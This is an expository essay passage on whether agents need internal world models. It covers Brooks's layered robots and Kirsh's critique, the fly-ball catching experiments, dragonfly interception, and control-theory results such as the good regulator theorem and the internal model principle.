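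Dynamicists reject Kaplan and Craver's standard for models of the latter kind. Van Gelder compared these models to accounts of the motion of planets, which are among the best explanations in science even though Newton offered no mechanism for gravity. He conceded that a poor dynamical model may be mere curve fitting, but thought this was no objection to dynamical models in general. Philosophers such as Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein add that a good dynamical model predicts what would happen under conditions nobody has yet tried. The finger model, for example, implies that the fingers' timing should become more variable just before the switch, as antiphase loses its stability, and Kelso and his colleagues found that it does.

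Schmidt, Carello and Turvey reported in 1990 that the same pattern appears when two people each swing a leg while watching the other. No nerves connect the two people, so the wiring between one person's hands cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern seems to be a feature of rhythmic movements coupled in a certain way, whatever couples them. An account of the circuits behind finger movements would miss that generality, which counts in favour of the dynamicists.

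However, this generality has a drawback, because the equation alone doesn't explain why b/a should fall as the fingers speed up. Haken and his colleagues explained the fall by deriving the equation from two coupled oscillators whose swings get smaller as they get faster, as people's finger movements do. This derivation is closer to the kind of explanation that Kaplan and Craver demand, but Haken and his colleagues did not identify the oscillators with any circuit in the nervous system.

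## Robots without world models and the catching of moving targets

Beer's agents operated in a simulated world of falling circles and diamonds. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had already built machines in a similar spirit that moved around real offices. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that a robot can act well without building an internal model of its surroundings and reasoning about it. His slogan for this idea, from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), was "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough.

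### Allen, Herbert and Toto

In a traditional robot, one module turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, another plans with that description, and a third carries out the plan. None of them produces any behaviour alone. Brooks built his robots from layers, each of which links sensors to motors and produces a complete piece of behaviour. His first robot, Allen, measured distances by sonar and had three layers:

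1. *Avoid obstacles.* Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. An object one metre away therefore pushes four times as hard as an object at two metres. Allen moves in the direction of the total push, and a separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
2. *Wander.* About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes from obstacles.
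3. *Explore.* This layer looks for distant places and steers towards them. Obstacles keep deflecting Allen, so the layer uses the turning of the wheels to measure where the robot has really gone, and corrects the heading.

With the first layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away. Brooks could add the other two layers without rewriting the first.

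Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks, and its modules sent one another no messages. One module drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can. The arm started searching when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. Herbert had no model of where cans come from, so it would also take a can that somebody put in its hand.

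Not all of Brooks's robots were as free of representations as Herbert. Toto followed walls and corridors, and whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused unit in its network came to represent that landmark and formed links to the units for neighbouring ones. A unit became more active when Toto was at its landmark. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a place, activity spread through the links from the unit for that place and guided the robot there. Brooks compared these units to the place cells of rats. Toto's units carry information about where the robot is, map onto a range of places and guide its movements, so they meet Thomson and Piccinini's three conditions for a representation.

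*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes a later passage in which Brooks complained that people had misread him. He had rejected explicit goals and traditional AI's complete, objective models, in which each object has its own symbol, but he allowed "partial models of the world". So his position is closer to van Gelder's objection to symbols than the title of his 1991 article suggests.

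### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He took Brooks to be claiming that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. He deliberately wrote "concepts" rather than "representations", because the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with edges and obstacles, and if correlation were enough for representation, Brooks was already using representations. Having a concept involves more than this. Somebody who has the concept of red can see what an apple and a tin of paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red too.

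Kirsh gave a good explanation of why the layers succeed. In a jigsaw puzzle, the gap and the piece contain all the information needed to tell whether they fit, and placing a correct piece never spoils a later move. The player has to know which corners to look at but doesn't have to plan. Similarly, a robot that looks for doors may need to detect only two opposite corners of the frame, as long as the doors are all of the same kind.

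This approach fails when the robot can't sense the information it needs. Kirsh listed activities that involve predicting other people, preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, following advice that isn't phrased from anyone's viewpoint, solving problems, or creating something, as most language use does. Several of these are what Clark and Toribio later called representation-hungry. A robot like Herbert might pour and stir tea, but somebody first has to work out how many cups are needed and whether the stacked tray can be carried safely to the parlour.

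Kirsh also made an argument about simple skills. A controller that picks up cola cans by detecting a red streak and a shiny curve does not work on a coffee cup. To treat the can and the cup alike, the robot has to extract more general properties, such as shape, texture and centre of mass. Kirsh called these intermediate representations, since they guide the hand but are not concepts the robot could reason with. This argument is harder for Brooks to dismiss than the tea example, because picking up cans was one of the skills his robots were supposed to have.

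Thornton (1994), in *How Much is Enough?*, tried to prove such intuitions. He imagined an agent that receives eight numbers between 1 and 9, the coordinates of four points, and must respond only if the points form a rectangle. No single number is enough to determine the answer, and there are about 43 million possible inputs, so an agent that reacted to particular values would need an enormous table of cases. A practical agent has to compare the numbers. Thornton counted any mechanism that detects such a relationship as a representation of it, and concluded that purely reactive agents can cope only with the most primitive surroundings. But a few comparison circuits between sensor and motor are not a model of the world, and Brooks could add them to a layer without giving up his principles.

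Brooks and Kirsh also interpret the history of life differently. Brooks pointed out that organisms that move and react took billions of years to evolve, while agriculture, writing and expert knowledge arrived within the last 20,000 years. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly easy once an organism can move and react. Kirsh thought that the later progress was so fast because people had acquired language and could store and pass on facts.

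By 2026, robotics had kept Brooks's emphasis on acting in the real world but mostly abandoned his hand-built layers. Many of the most capable robots run on large trained networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, without an explicit map or list of objects. Others use a world model, which Brooks advised against. In 2025, for example, Meta controlled robot arms with V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from video to predict how a scene will change and uses its predictions to choose actions.

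### Running so that the ball's image rises steadily

An outfielder in baseball has to reach the place where the ball will be in several seconds. This looks like one of the activities on Kirsh's list, because the fielder is preparing for an event they can't yet sense. One explanation is that the fielder's brain predicts the landing point from an internal model of how balls fly. The physicist Seville Chapman suggested another in 1968. According to *Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009), he showed that a fielder can get there by "zeroing out" the ball's optical acceleration.

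Suppose that the ball flies straight towards the fielder with horizontal speed u and stays in the air for a time T. If we ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes, the ball's height at time t is

y = (g/2) t (T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder who is already standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance u(T − t) from the ball. The elevation angle γ is the angle at which the fielder looks up at it, and its tangent is the height divided by the distance:

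tan γ = (g/2) t (T − t) / u(T − t) = (g/2u) t

The factor (T − t) cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. For fielders in other places, it doesn't cancel. Let g be 10 metres per second squared, u 15 metres per second and T four seconds, so that the ball lands 60 metres from the bat. Three fielders who stand still will see this:

| Time (seconds) | Height (metres) | tan γ at the landing point | tan γ from 10 metres too far back | tan γ from 10 metres too far forward |
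|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

Optical acceleration is the change in the rate at which the tangent rises. It is zero for a fielder at the landing point, negative for one too far back and positive for one too far forward. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* bases a control rule on the same three cases, which is to run forward if the image slows down and back if it speeds up.

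The fielder doesn't need to know the landing point to follow this rule. One who starts 10 metres too far back and runs forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second sees tangents of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86, which again rise in equal steps, and arrives at the same time as the ball. The rule works in general because the horizontal distance to the ball always equals its height divided by tan γ. If the fielder keeps the tangent rising steadily, it is well above zero when the ball's height reaches zero, so the distance must be zero too.

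That argument does not require the ball to follow a parabola, which matters because air slows real balls and some high pop-ups even loop. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) report that fielders keep optical acceleration near zero for pop-ups as well.

*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, by two psychologists who favour explanations of this kind, calls this *prospective control* because the fielder reaches the ball by responding to its current motion, without predicting its future motion. The fielder needs some internal signal for optical acceleration, but no part of the fielder has to encode the ball's trajectory. By Bechtel's broad standard, that signal represents being too far forward or too far back, and theorems about controllers may imply that the control loop contains a model in some weaker sense.

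For balls hit to one side, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed in 1995 that fielders follow a *linear optical trajectory*, running so that the ball's image moves along a straight line. If β is the angle by which the image has drifted sideways from the batter, the fielder keeps the ratio tan γ / tan β constant. With a ratio of 2, for instance, the tangents might be 0.2 and 0.1 at one moment and 0.6 and 0.3 later. The image may speed up or slow down as long as it stays on the line. Supporters of Chapman's rule treat the two directions separately. They propose that the fielder cancels the image's vertical acceleration by running forward or back, and handles the sideways motion by keeping the ball at a constant bearing or letting the bearing change at a steady rate.

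### Balls that no pitcher could throw

With normal balls, all these accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore used virtual balls and, on some trials, altered their vertical motion in mid-flight in ways that broke the laws of physics. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), the participants were eight men and four women, all experienced players. They wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

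The ball in the table shows why this helps. If it stopped accelerating at its highest point and came down at a steady 10 metres per second, it would still land after four seconds in the same place. A fielder who had predicted the landing point during the first half of the flight would have no reason to move. A fielder following Chapman's rule, however, would see the image suddenly stop rising, since the tangent would stay at 0.67, and would have to run about five metres forward and then back again to keep it rising at the old rate. The linear rule ties the vertical and sideways movements of the image together, so it predicts that on a ball hit to one side, a change in the vertical motion should also affect how the fielder runs sideways.

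The players' behaviour matched the predictions of Chapman's rule and not those of the other two accounts. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), they tracked the ball continuously and ran forward or back to cancel its optical acceleration. Fink and his colleagues concluded that vision guides the fielder "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". According to Brown University (2010), William Warren thought the finding contradicted popular theories that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

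The result is strong evidence against the idea that fielders predict once and then run, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising their prediction. In the imaginary flight above, the ball is 10 metres up after three seconds and falling at 10 metres per second. A fielder who assumes normal gravity from then on would expect it to land four metres in front of the true landing point. Chapman's rule puts the fielder five metres in front at that moment, so a fielder using either method would run forward.

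For the same reason, eye movements don't settle the matter. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* disputes the claim that good fielders look at the ball, work out where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. The fielders it studied kept watching almost until the catch, or until they gave up. This again counts against a single early prediction, but anyone who updates a prediction has to watch the ball too.

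A fielder who appears to follow an optical rule may be following an optimal plan. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, discusses a model by Boris Belousov and colleagues that treats catching as control under uncertainty. The simulated catcher chooses the movements most likely to succeed, given its reaction time and its noisy view of the ball. When it has enough time to watch the ball, its best movements resemble those the optical rules would produce, but when it reacts too slowly for the flight, it relies on prediction instead. The optical rules may therefore describe how a good fielder runs without describing how the brain produces that running.

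### Changing gravity by ten per cent

Borja Aguado and Joan López-Moliner altered gravity to distinguish Chapman's rule from continuous prediction. A fielder who predicts must assume a value for gravity, and will make mistakes if that value is wrong. Chapman's rule contains no value for gravity, so a fielder who follows it cannot make such mistakes.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, start from an equation for how long a ball will stay in the air. Just after launch it is

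T = 2sγ̇ / (gθ)

where s is the ball's real diameter, θ the angle it fills in the fielder's view, and γ̇ the rate at which the elevation angle is rising. The equation is easier to follow in steps. A ball of known size that looks small must be far away, and its distance is s/θ. Multiplying this by γ̇ gives its upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by g gives the flight time. If the ball in the table were a football 22 centimetres wide, it would fill an angle of 0.0037 radians at 60 metres, and its elevation angle would at first rise by a third of a radian per second. The equation gives the correct four seconds. If gravity were really 11 and the fielder assumed 10, the ball would come down after about 3.6 seconds while the fielder still expected four.

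The analysis included eleven people. In virtual reality, each saw 900 footballs launched from 40 metres away, which landed in various directions three metres from the person's starting position. Gravity and ball size were normal, or 10 per cent above or below normal. The ball vanished after nine-tenths of its flight. Participants kept moving towards where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. They received no feedback on their performance.

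When gravity was higher than on Earth, people took more curved paths when running forward and straighter ones when running backward. A simulated fielder that followed the optical rules took less curved paths when running forward, even with extra adjustable settings. A simulated fielder that kept updating a prediction reproduced the human pattern. It also matched the participants' speeds slightly better, explaining about 98 per cent of the variation in forward and backward speed, against 96 per cent for the optical rules.

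The predictive fielder worked best with a gravity value weighted 19 per cent towards Earth's and 81 per cent towards the virtual world's, which participants could pick up from how the ball's image moved. When virtual gravity is 10 per cent higher than Earth's, this weighted value is less than 2 per cent off the virtual one, an error of about 0.06 seconds on a 3.5-second flight. So if people use a model of gravity when they run, they mostly fit it to what they see.

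The results for ball size fit the theory less well. The equation depends on ball size as much as on gravity, but size had no clear effect on the participants' paths. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people relied on the ball's actual size rather than a remembered one, although it isn't obvious how they could have known the actual size. The conditions also favoured prediction, since the ball disappeared before landing and nobody had to catch it. Fink's players could watch the ball and correct themselves. Aguado and López-Moliner accept that their model and the optical rules make nearly indistinguishable predictions for Fink's experiment, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

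Together, the experiments suggest that a fielder who can see the ball can run to it using a simple rule, without a model of its flight, though people may use such a model anyway. Fielders can use Chapman's rule to correct their running, but not to decide whether to run at all, because it does not show whether they are fast enough to get there. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tried to extend the rule to include a fielder's maximum speed and acceleration, and concluded that people do not use this method to judge whether a ball is catchable. People might instead predict the landing point or use some other visual cue that nobody has identified.

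The button presses gave clearer evidence of a model than the running did. When gravity was too high, participants pressed later relative to the ball's return, as they would if they expected it to fall at the usual rate. They also pressed earlier for balls that were larger than normal. Earth's gravity seemed to count for about half of the mixture, compared with a fifth for the running. That makes sense, because the ball was out of sight by then and participants had to rely on expectation instead of vision.

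### Catching a ball in orbit

Experimenters on Earth cannot stop gravity from accelerating a real ball, so for *Does the brain model Newton's laws?* (2001), Joseph McIntyre and colleagues tested astronauts aboard a space shuttle. A device above the astronaut's hand launched a ball downwards at various speeds. In orbit, the ball kept its launch speed, whereas on the ground it accelerated.

The experiment compares two ways of timing a catch. The first uses only the ball's distance and current speed, which vision can supply. The second also assumes that the ball accelerates as it falls. If the ball is one metre above the hand and moving down at 2 metres per second, dividing distance by speed gives an arrival time of half a second. This is exactly right in orbit, but a person who relied on it on Earth would be late, because the ball speeds up and arrives after 0.29 seconds. A person who assumed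 acceleration would be accurate on Earth but would expect the ball about a fifth of a second too early in orbit.

In orbit, the astronauts started their catching movements earlier relative to the ball's arrival than they did on the ground. They could see the ball moving at constant speed and feel that they were weightless, but still acted as if the ball would accelerate. McIntyre and his colleagues concluded that the brain supplements vision with an internal model of gravity.

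A habit could have the same effect. After a lifetime of catching on Earth, a person may have learned to start moving when a falling ball looks a certain way, and in orbit that moment comes too soon. A single learned cue works for the heights and speeds the person has practised, whereas a model of gravity also gives the right timing for new combinations. The range of launch speeds makes the simplest habit, closing the hand when the ball reaches a fixed distance, an unlikely explanation. It doesn't exclude a habit that takes speed into account, though a habit flexible enough to cover every fall would amount to a model.

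Fielders have good reason to rely on expectation more when closing the hand than when running. They have several seconds to run, and can correct an error as soon as they see it. The hand must close within a few hundredths of a second, and the brain must send the command before the ball arrives. People are also poor at seeing whether something is accelerating. Fielders can time the catch in advance, without having to see the acceleration, if they assume that the ball falls as things on Earth always do.

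### Dragonflies that look ahead

Dragonflies catch flying insects in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to correct errors. Zoologists had explained these catches with another optical rule. If you keep a moving object at a constant bearing while it gets closer, you will collide with it. A dragonfly that turns whenever its prey drifts across its view will therefore intercept the prey without predicting its path.

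Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015), in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, put small markers on dragonflies and used high-speed cameras to track the head and body separately during the chase. The head turned to keep the prey's image almost still in the sharpest part of the eye. This is difficult because the image moves both when the prey moves and when the dragonfly turns its body. If the body turned at 500 degrees per second and the head merely followed the image after a 40-millisecond delay, the image would slip by 20 degrees before the head responded.

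The dragonfly's head movements compensated for the body's turns and the prey's expected motion with hardly any delay. Mischiati and colleagues infer that the dragonfly uses a model of its own body to predict how its commands to the wings will shift the prey's image, and a model of the prey's motion to predict where it is heading. When the prey changed course unexpectedly, the head responded late, as it must if the dragonfly has to see a change before it can react.

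The dragonflies also turned their bodies to line up with the prey's flight path even while the prey flew straight, so they were not steering only in reaction to drift. The angle between head and body seemed to guide these turns, which the optical rule does not explain.

The head's compensation for the body's turns could be partly mechanical, since a loosely attached head tends to stay still when the body rotates beneath it. But inertia cannot make the head follow the prey's expected path, which requires a model of the prey. That model may be very simple, perhaps only the assumption that the prey will keep moving as before. Even so, unlike the fielder's signal for optical acceleration, it is a state that anticipates visual input, and it is wrong whenever the prey swerves.

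The attack flights of some other hunters can be explained without prediction. In 2018, Samuel Fabian and colleagues showed that a single feedback rule accounts for the attack flights of two predatory flies, a killer fly and a small robber fly. The rule, *proportional navigation*, also guides many missiles. The attacker turns at a fixed multiple of the rate at which the direction to its target changes, so if the multiple is 3 and the direction swings by 10 degrees per second, the attacker turns by 30 degrees per second. Caroline Brighton and colleagues had found in 2017 that the same rule describes the final stage of peregrine falcons' attacks. Neither result rules out that these animals make predictions, for instance to keep their eyes steady, but the flight paths show no sign of it.

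So intercepting a moving target does not in itself require a model, even at the speed of a killer fly. The dragonfly seems to use its predictions more specifically to hold the prey steady in view while its own body turns. A robot like Brooks's, with a camera on a moving neck, would face the same problem, and sampling the world more often would not solve it if the camera's signals arrived too late.

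## Proofs that a good controller must contain a model

Experiments have given mixed results on whether fielders, dragonflies and robots need internal models. Some engineers and mathematicians have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If such a proof holds, Brooks must have built models into his robots without realising it. But "model" means something different in each theorem, and in some of them very little is needed to count as one.

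### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby were cyberneticians, who study control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they wanted to tell neuroscientists what a brain must do to keep the organism alive.

In their set-up, the state of a system, S, and what a regulator does, R, together determine an outcome, Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes the bird's path and the wind, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero when the outcome never varies.

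Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state, R = h(S). Suppose that S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the regulator also chooses 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome Z is the remainder after dividing R + S by 3. If the regulator always chooses 0, Z has the same entropy as S, 1.58 bits. If it chooses 0 when S is 0, 2 when S is 1, and 1 when S is 2, Z is always 0 and its entropy is zero. If this regulator instead chooses between 0 and 1 at random whenever S is 0, Z is 0 five times out of six and 1 otherwise, and its entropy rises to 0.65 bits. Always making the choice that leads to the more common outcome would bring the entropy back down. The general proof likewise shows that a regulator cannot be optimal if its random choices affect the outcome. Any other random choices are unnecessary, so in the simplest optimal regulator R depends only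 on S.

Conant and Ashby's conclusion is much weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these "unnecessarily complex". An optimal regulator also doesn't have to achieve anything good, because it is only required to minimise the entropy of the outcomes. A hunter who misses every bird meets this requirement as well as one who hits every bird, since both reduce the entropy of hits and misses to zero.

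The usual criticism concerns the word "model", which here means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this function may be constant. If the best policy is to act the same way in every state, a regulator that does so counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S, so a regulator that copied its input to its output could qualify. He called the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen in mathematics.

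### Wentworth's repaired version

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator must construct something that deserves to be called a model. In his version, the regulator first observes X, which is evidence about the system's state, and keeps a summary of it, M. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it must choose its action using only M and Y.

Suppose someone looks at the evening sky and may keep one short note overnight. In the morning a bookmaker offers them a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, which they must buy or refuse. At 65p, they should buy if the sky meant a 70 per cent chance of rain and refuse if it meant 60 per cent, so the note must distinguish the two. Since the bookmaker may name any price, the note must determine the exact probability. But it doesn't have to record whether the sky was red or grey if both meant the same chance of rain. The shortest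 note that always leads to the right decision therefore contains only the probability of rain.

Wentworth proved the general form of this result. M must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states given X, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. It has to retain early information until it acts.
3. It retains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
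4. The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one of them.

This is a substantial notion of a model, because M is an internal state by construction, it corresponds to what the evidence implies about the world, and the regulator's decisions depend on it. But the regulator is forced to have a model only because the conditions are demanding. If the bookmaker always charged 50p, a note of whether rain was more likely than not would be enough. A robot like Herbert avoids the second condition by looking again instead of remembering. Brains are not optimal, and may keep information they never need.

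### Removing the last tenth of an error

Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. They thought regulators that sense only their own error were inferior, because they can't react until something has gone wrong. But most engineered controllers work from the error, and the *internal model principle* applies to them.

Let x be how far a room is above its target temperature, u the push from a heating and cooling unit, and d the steady warming effect of the sun, all in convenient units:

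x′ = −x + u + d

If d = 1 and the unit is off, the room settles at x = 1. Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with u = −9x. At rest, 0 = −x − 9x + 1, so x = 0.1. A stronger controller with u = −99x would leave an error of 0.01. No controller of this kind can remove the error entirely, because it pushes only while there is an error.

The remedy is to add up the error over time. Let z be this running total, so that z′ = x, and let the controller use both:

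u = −9x − 9z

Now the system can come to rest only at x = 0, since z changes as long as there is any error. With x = 0, the first equation becomes 9z = d, so z settles at d/9. If the sun comes out at time 0, this happens:

| Time | Error, x | Push from the running total, 9z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The same controller removes the error for any constant d, even if the room loses heat faster than expected. A unit with no sensor that applied a constant u = −1 would also produce zero error when d is exactly 1, but would leave an error of 0.2 if d rose to 1.2.

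Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that controllers of linear systems need such a component. To keep removing the error when the system's parameters change slightly, a controller must receive feedback about the quantity it controls and contain a model of the dynamics that generate the outside signals. In the example, the sun's effect obeys d′ = 0. The running total is a model of that effect only in the sense that it obeys the same equation, z′ = 0, when the error is zero.

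A different disturbance needs a different model. If the sun's effect varies as sin t, the controller with the running total leaves an error that oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.08. To remove this error, the controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency by itself.

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) restated the result without assuming linear equations. He assumed that the whole system always settles into a pattern set by the outside signal, with zero error. He also assumed that only error drives the controller, and that the controller's states distinguish the states of the outside signal. It follows that each state of the signal has its own matching controller state. Whenever the signal moves to its next state, the controller moves to the matching one, even though there is no error to drive it.

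Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions. Some extra condition is always necessary, because a system that always outputs zero has no error but also no model. Francis and Wonham required the control to keep working when the system changes, while Sontag required the system's output to react to sudden changes in the signal before returning to normal. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls one of the assumptions Hepburn and Wonham used to extend the principle "rather difficult to motivate".

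The principle also applies only to perfect control. The Watt governor leaves a small error after a lasting change in load, so the principle does not require it to contain a model.

### Does the running total represent the sunshine?

There is a good case that z represents the sunshine. Once the room has settled, the thermometer reads the same whether d is 1 or 2, and only z differs within the controller. So z carries information about the sunshine, its values map onto the possible strengths of the sun, and it guides what the controller does. These are Thomson and Piccinini's three conditions for a sensory representation.

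The running total can also be wrong. If the sun suddenly goes in, z still has its old value, and the controller keeps cooling as if the sun were still out. The room drops to about 0.08 below its target before z catches up. If the thermometer fails and always reads zero error, z keeps its value, and the room stays at the right temperature as long as the sunshine doesn't change. The fly's compass does something similar in the dark. Sontag suggests thinking of this part of a controller as generating its "best guess" of the outside signal.

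But the guess may not be about the sun. If the unit pushes 10 per cent harder than specified, the error still goes to zero, but 9z settles at 0.91 instead of 1. This is because z tracks the required push, which equals d only when the unit has its specified strength. One could say that z misrepresents the sun or that it correctly represents the required push, and nothing in the controller favours either description. The frog's convexity detectors raise the same problem.

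Sontag's biological example makes the generous reading look less attractive. When the concentration of a chemical around the bacterium *E. coli* changes, the activity of its receptors changes too, but it returns to its usual level if the new concentration persists. In the equations Sontag analyses, the total amount of receptor changes at a rate given by the difference between the activity and its usual level, so this amount is a running total of the error. If z represents sunshine, the amount of receptor represents the chemical's concentration. Ramsey would presumably call the amount a causal mediator.

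Whatever z represents, the model is narrow. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that a home thermostat needs a copy of whatever generates the weather and the schedule of target temperatures, but not of the room and its heater. Even that copy can be very crude, since a running total treats clouds, open windows and visitors alike as a constant push of unknown size. Wonham introduced his principle by referring to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that the brain uses a working model of reality to predict events, but the running total contains only the prediction that things will stay as they are.

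### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

The theorems so far need strong assumptions, and researchers have built many simulated animals that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cover these cases by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

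Take a heater with two states, on and off. At each step the room gets one degree warmer if the heater is on and one degree cooler if it is off. The heater switches on if the room is then at 19°C or below, switches off at 21°C or above, and otherwise stays as it is. The observer decides that temperatures from 19 to 21 are good. The next ingredient is a set of combined states of heater and room that are all good and that the system never leaves. Here is one:

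(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 20), (off, 21)

The observer reads the heater's beliefs off this list. When the heater is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, since those are the temperatures paired with "on". When it is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Somebody who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and that the heater is on can infer that the room will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21 or above, the room must be at 21. The heater switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way. They prove that an agent keeps the combined system within the good states if and only if an observer can ascribe such beliefs to it and every belief implies that the current state is good.

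This implies almost nothing about the agent's insides. As Virgo and colleagues say, the beliefs are the list of states "in disguise". A different observer could choose different good states or a different list, and so ascribe different beliefs to the same heater. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single, unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal states change with each clue. They leave it to further work to say how trivial or substantial a given model is.

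Their result is much closer to the dynamical side of the debate than the paper's title suggests. They write that their models "arise from the dynamics rather than being invoked to explain them". Explaining the heater's success by its beliefs would be circular, because the observer derived those beliefs from that success.

### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to recover facts about the real environment rather than beliefs that an observer has chosen. They define a world model as a table that gives, for every state s and action a, the probability that the next state will be s′.

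They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the full state and can take at least two actions. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to n sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

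The researchers find a single probability by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose that a robot slips with probability 0.3 when it drives up a wet ramp. They ask it to drive up the ramp ten times and either slip at most r times or slip more than r times. The robot can choose either alternative, and its actions show which one it is pursuing.

| r | Chance of at most r slips | Chance of more than r slips | What the best agent pursues |
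|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

The agent switches at r = 3. The best agent would switch there only if the probability of slipping were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the researchers have learned roughly how slippery the ramp is without looking inside the robot or watching it slip. More attempts narrow the range. The researchers repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state.

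If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 this gives:

| Number of sub-goals, n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must therefore reflect its environment's probabilities accurately, provided it keeps up this standard on very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened.

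The bound gives no information when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method would either. Even if an agent chooses perfectly among actions whose results matter only at the next step, its choices are not enough to recover any of the probabilities. For instance, it would choose an action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time over one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 90 and 10 per cent.

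The theorem does not cover specialists either, because its method is to change the goal and see how the agent's choice changes, which requires an agent that is competent at a whole family of goals. An outfielder's rule for running to a fly ball serves one goal, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the rule contains a model of the ball's flight.

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on some, which breaks the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

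In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Tom Everitt varied the environment instead of the goal. They concluded that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model, which specifies what influences what. Someone who takes an umbrella when the barometer falls may do well for years without knowing whether barometers cause rain. But if a child starts playing with the needle, only someone who knows that the needle doesn't affect the weather will keep making good decisions. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because two variables can be correlated in the same way whichever one is the cause.

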